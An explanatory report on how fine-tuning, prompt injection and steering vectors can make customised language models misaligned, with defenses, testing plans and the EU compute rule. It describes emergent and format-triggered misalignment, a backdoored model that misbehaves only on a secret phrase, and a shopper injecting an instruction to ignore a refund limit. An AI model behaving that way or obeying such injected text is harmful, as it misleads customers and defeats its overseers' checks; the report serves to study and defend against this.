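Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of eight areas, from health to car repair, caused more misalignment than fine-tuning on insecure code. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 27% for models fine-tuned on narrow medical data, 35% for financial data and 27% for sports data.

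The broadest comparison so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, which produced 104 adapters. They then tested eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, on topics outside the training data. For each behavior, they measured

(rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

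A score of 0 means no change, and a score of 1 means every scored answer was bad. The averages ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with Llama-3.3-70B at 0.306, and showed no clear link to model size. Ministral also lost nearly 7 points on capability tests, so general damage may explain part of its score. Qwen's near-zero score may be due to its design, since the adapter covered the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers.

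For most of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained adapters on the same prompts with good answers, and these adapters showed almost no change. This should reassure a company whose training data is accurate. In customer support, the most likely source of trouble would be old replies that misled shoppers about their rights.

A single misalignment rate can miss harmful changes in a model's behavior. Adapters trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of zero on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, yet their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Among pairs of adapters with the same rate on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior.

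Standard questions can also miss misalignment that depends on the wording of the request. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers in a code format resembling the training data. The company should therefore ask its safety questions both in plain form and in the exact format of its live requests.

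### Why narrow training spreads

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after training, using a sparse autoencoder to separate them into features. One feature that became more active after training normally activates on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

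Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining. Strengthening a character who gives bad advice easily makes the bad answers in the training data more probable, but it also brings out that character's other bad habits. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found supporting evidence in four open models. Steering with individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and similar material in a pretraining collection included many stories about villains.

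Another possible explanation is that narrow training wears away safety training. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues saw about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The original model does seem to matter in other ways, since *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) partly predicted the alignment scores of later answers from activations recorded before the narrow training. Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation rests on different models and data, so no one has yet tested them against each other.

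### Defenses during training

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared several defenses on Qwen2.5-7B. The first two numeric columns are averages over four harmful datasets. The last column shows how well the model learned a harmless task, arithmetic with the symbols' meanings swapped.

| Defense | Misaligned answers (%) | Incoherent answers (%) | Swapped arithmetic (%) |
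|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 30.0 |
| Penalty for moving away from the original model | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| "Evil" vector added during training | 0.8 | 4.1 | 34.9 |
| "Evil" system prompt during training | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| 5% extra safe examples, random | 2.2 | 18.5 | 28.5 |
| 5% extra safe examples, selected | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.1 |

The penalty is a KL divergence, as in the objective behind DPO. It stopped the model from learning the swapped arithmetic but did not interfere with learning to answer questions in Faroese. The "evil" vector and prompt supply the bad trait from outside during training, so training is less likely to build it into the weights, and the developer removes them afterwards. The vector worked well in supervised training but badly in reinforcement learning, where accuracy on mathematics fell to 38%, compared with 91% without it.

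The examples were selected because deliberately misaligned models assigned them much lower probabilities than the original model did. They gave the best balance overall, though most of these figures come from single runs. For 1,000 training messages, the company would need only 50 of these examples.

Dubiński and colleagues' results show that mixing in good data does not fully solve the problem. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, it only partly protected refusals. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised its harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 500 safety examples to the training data lowered the rate only to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did no better.

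Another approach is to restrict the weight changes themselves. SafeLoRA estimates the directions in which safety training moved the weights by subtracting an unaligned model's weights from those of the aligned model. If an adapter update strays too far from those directions, SafeLoRA projects it onto them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. On mathematics, the most accurate SafeLoRA version had 67.8% accuracy and 3.2% harmful answers, compared with 68.5% and 6.9% for ordinary LoRA. But on science reasoning and yes/no questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version gave more harmful answers than ordinary LoRA.

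A related method, SaLoRA, did little against deliberately harmful data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that when such data made up 5% of the training set, attacks succeeded 94–96% of the time with LoRA and 84–88% with SaLoRA. The company therefore has to check its data whichever defense it uses.

Further training can also repair a model. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. But Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment in code-like formats after training on 10,000 good examples. The company would be safer discarding a bad adapter, cleaning the data and starting again from the base model.

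### Instructions that other text can override

A company that doesn't change the weights avoids these training effects, but its rules are then in the same input as text from strangers. A shopper might claim to be a manager and tell the agent to ignore the refund limit. Prompt injection can also come through retrieved text, such as a product review or an email. The model receives it all as one sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each part came from, but only training determines how much the model relies on those markers.

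In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to rank instructions by source. The developer's system prompt comes first, then the user's messages, then text from tools and web pages. The model learns to follow a lower-ranked instruction that is compatible with the higher-ranked ones, such as a user's request for a reply in Spanish. If they conflict, it learns to respond as though the lower-ranked instruction were absent. This training made GPT-3.5 Turbo more resistant to attacks, including kinds it had not seen in training, but the model also refused some harmless requests.

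The ranking is a learned tendency, so it can fail, and further fine-tuning might weaken it as it can weaken refusals. Moving the refund rules into an adapter doesn't remove the risk, because the model still reads the shopper's message. The company should enforce important limits outside the model. If code checks every refund against the order and a maximum amount, an injected instruction cannot raise that maximum.

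### Steering vectors and refusals

Steering can weaken refusals even when the vector has an unrelated purpose. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on three traits: accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness. They measured how often the model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, many of them disguised with known tricks. The average rate rose from 1.5% without steering to 12.5% with it, and the worst case rose from 4.7% to 51.2%.

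Xiong and colleagues found the same problem with vectors for more ordinary purposes. One made three older models more willing to answer harmless questions, and another made them more likely to produce valid JSON. Both made the models easier to attack, and in some tests more than 80% of attacks succeeded. A refusal usually starts in the first few words, and these vectors make other openings more likely. Constrained decoding could have a similar effect if the permitted format leaves no way to refuse, so the company should use a format that allows refusals.

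Researchers disagree about how to identify a dangerous vector. Earlier work found that adding a particular "refusal direction" to a model's activations makes it refuse. According to *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), a vector's overlap with this direction correlates with the damage, and removing the overlap consistently reduces it. In Li and Kasneci's tests on Llama, removing it lowered the average attack success only from 12.5% to 10.8%. They had better results when they used training to find the direction r to remove:

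v′ = v − (r · v)r

Here v is the steering vector and r has length 1. Training optimizes r to restore refusals of harmful requests without losing the steering effect or causing more refusals of harmless ones. The corrected vectors lowered the average to 2.3%.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found no positive correlation between a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusals. They steered three models on about 50 behaviors each and scored the answers on 67 behaviors. Steering one behavior significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. The company therefore has to test how the steered model behaves, because checking the "warm reply" vector's angle to one known direction doesn't show that the vector is safe.

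### What a reviewer can read and undo

A text prompt is the easiest customization to oversee. A manager with no technical training can read the refund rules, compare two versions and find an overly generous promise. Reading the prompt catches many mistakes before any customer sees them, but it is not a full check, because harmless-looking sentences can change a model's behavior, as the GEPA experiments showed.

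Nobody can read an adapter, a vector prompt or a steering vector in this way. Staff can review the examples that produced it, then judge the result by its behavior, but these checks can fail if someone has tampered with the data. Qi and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on ordinary tests and 63.3% with the phrase. The company should therefore be wary of adapters from strangers, even those that score well on safety tests.

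Examining the model's internal activations may eventually help. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which their behavioral tests showed no misalignment. This method requires a sparse autoencoder for the model being checked, and researchers have mostly tested it on problems they already knew about.

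Staff can remove a prompt, a vector or an unmerged adapter starting with the next request, but to undo a merged adapter, they have to load another copy of the model.

### Testing 500 variants of one model

Testing the base model once gives the company a baseline, but it does not show that 500 customized versions are safe. Domingues and colleagues' adapters behaved very differently depending on their training data, even on the same base model. Apple told developers to evaluate every adapter, including its safety, for each model version.

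Testing only a sample of adapters can leave many unsafe ones undetected. If 27 of the 500 were unsafe, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about one time in 20. But it is practical to test every adapter automatically. Asking each one 1,840 questions produces 920,000 answers. If they average 150 tokens, one H100 would take about a day to generate them at the speed measured for 128 Mistral adapters. Judging the answers would take additional time.

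If the company used a cutoff that a harmless adapter exceeds 5% of the time, about 25 of 500 harmless adapters would fail by chance. Staff should therefore retest failed adapters on new questions before investigating them. They can also save effort by matching the checks to what the model can do in each task. A model that only outputs fixed labels needs checks for harmful mistakes, such as missed fraud reports. One that writes to customers needs the full set of safety questions, and one that can issue refunds also needs tests with injected instructions.

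### The EU rule on modified models

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, among other duties. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model usually takes on these duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The duties then cover only the modification. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model is classed as posing systemic risk.

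Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the limit is 2.4 × 10²³. The company's three training runs for refund sorting process 900,000 tokens, which takes at most 4.3 × 10¹⁶ operations. The limit is more than five million times that amount, and about 11,000 times what training adapters for all 500 tasks would take.

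The rule is based on the amount of computing used in training, which is a poor guide to safety. Qi and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals by training it on a hundred examples, which takes far too little computing to reach the limit. Other duties in the Act depend on how a company uses AI, so staying below the limit does not exempt it from them.

### Release checks

The company should test the old and new versions of the model with the same safety questions, both on their own and in the format used for the deployed task. It should count each kind of harm separately. The test should also include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look safe.

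| Approach | Additional checks | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | A second person reads every change; staff test customer messages and retrieved documents that contradict the rules | An injected instruction causes an unauthorized action or reveals private data |
| Vector prompt | Staff review the training examples and compare answers with and without the vectors | Harmful answers increase, and increase again on new questions |
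| Steering vector | Staff test every strength in use, including with disguised harmful requests | Refusals of harmful requests fall at any of those strengths |
| Separate adapter | Staff review the training examples, run the injection tests and practice switching the adapter off | Harmful answers increase on both sets of questions, or the review finds harmful or misleading examples |
| Merged adapter or full fine-tuning | The same checks, plus a practice return to the previous model | Any adapter check fails, or the previous model does not load |

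Suppose the original model gives 94 harmful answers to 1,840 questions, and 131 with a new adapter for writing replies. A second set of questions shows a similar increase, so staff stop the release and review the training data. They find and remove 60 old replies that wrongly told shoppers they had no right to a refund. Then they train a new adapter from the base model and rerun all the tests.
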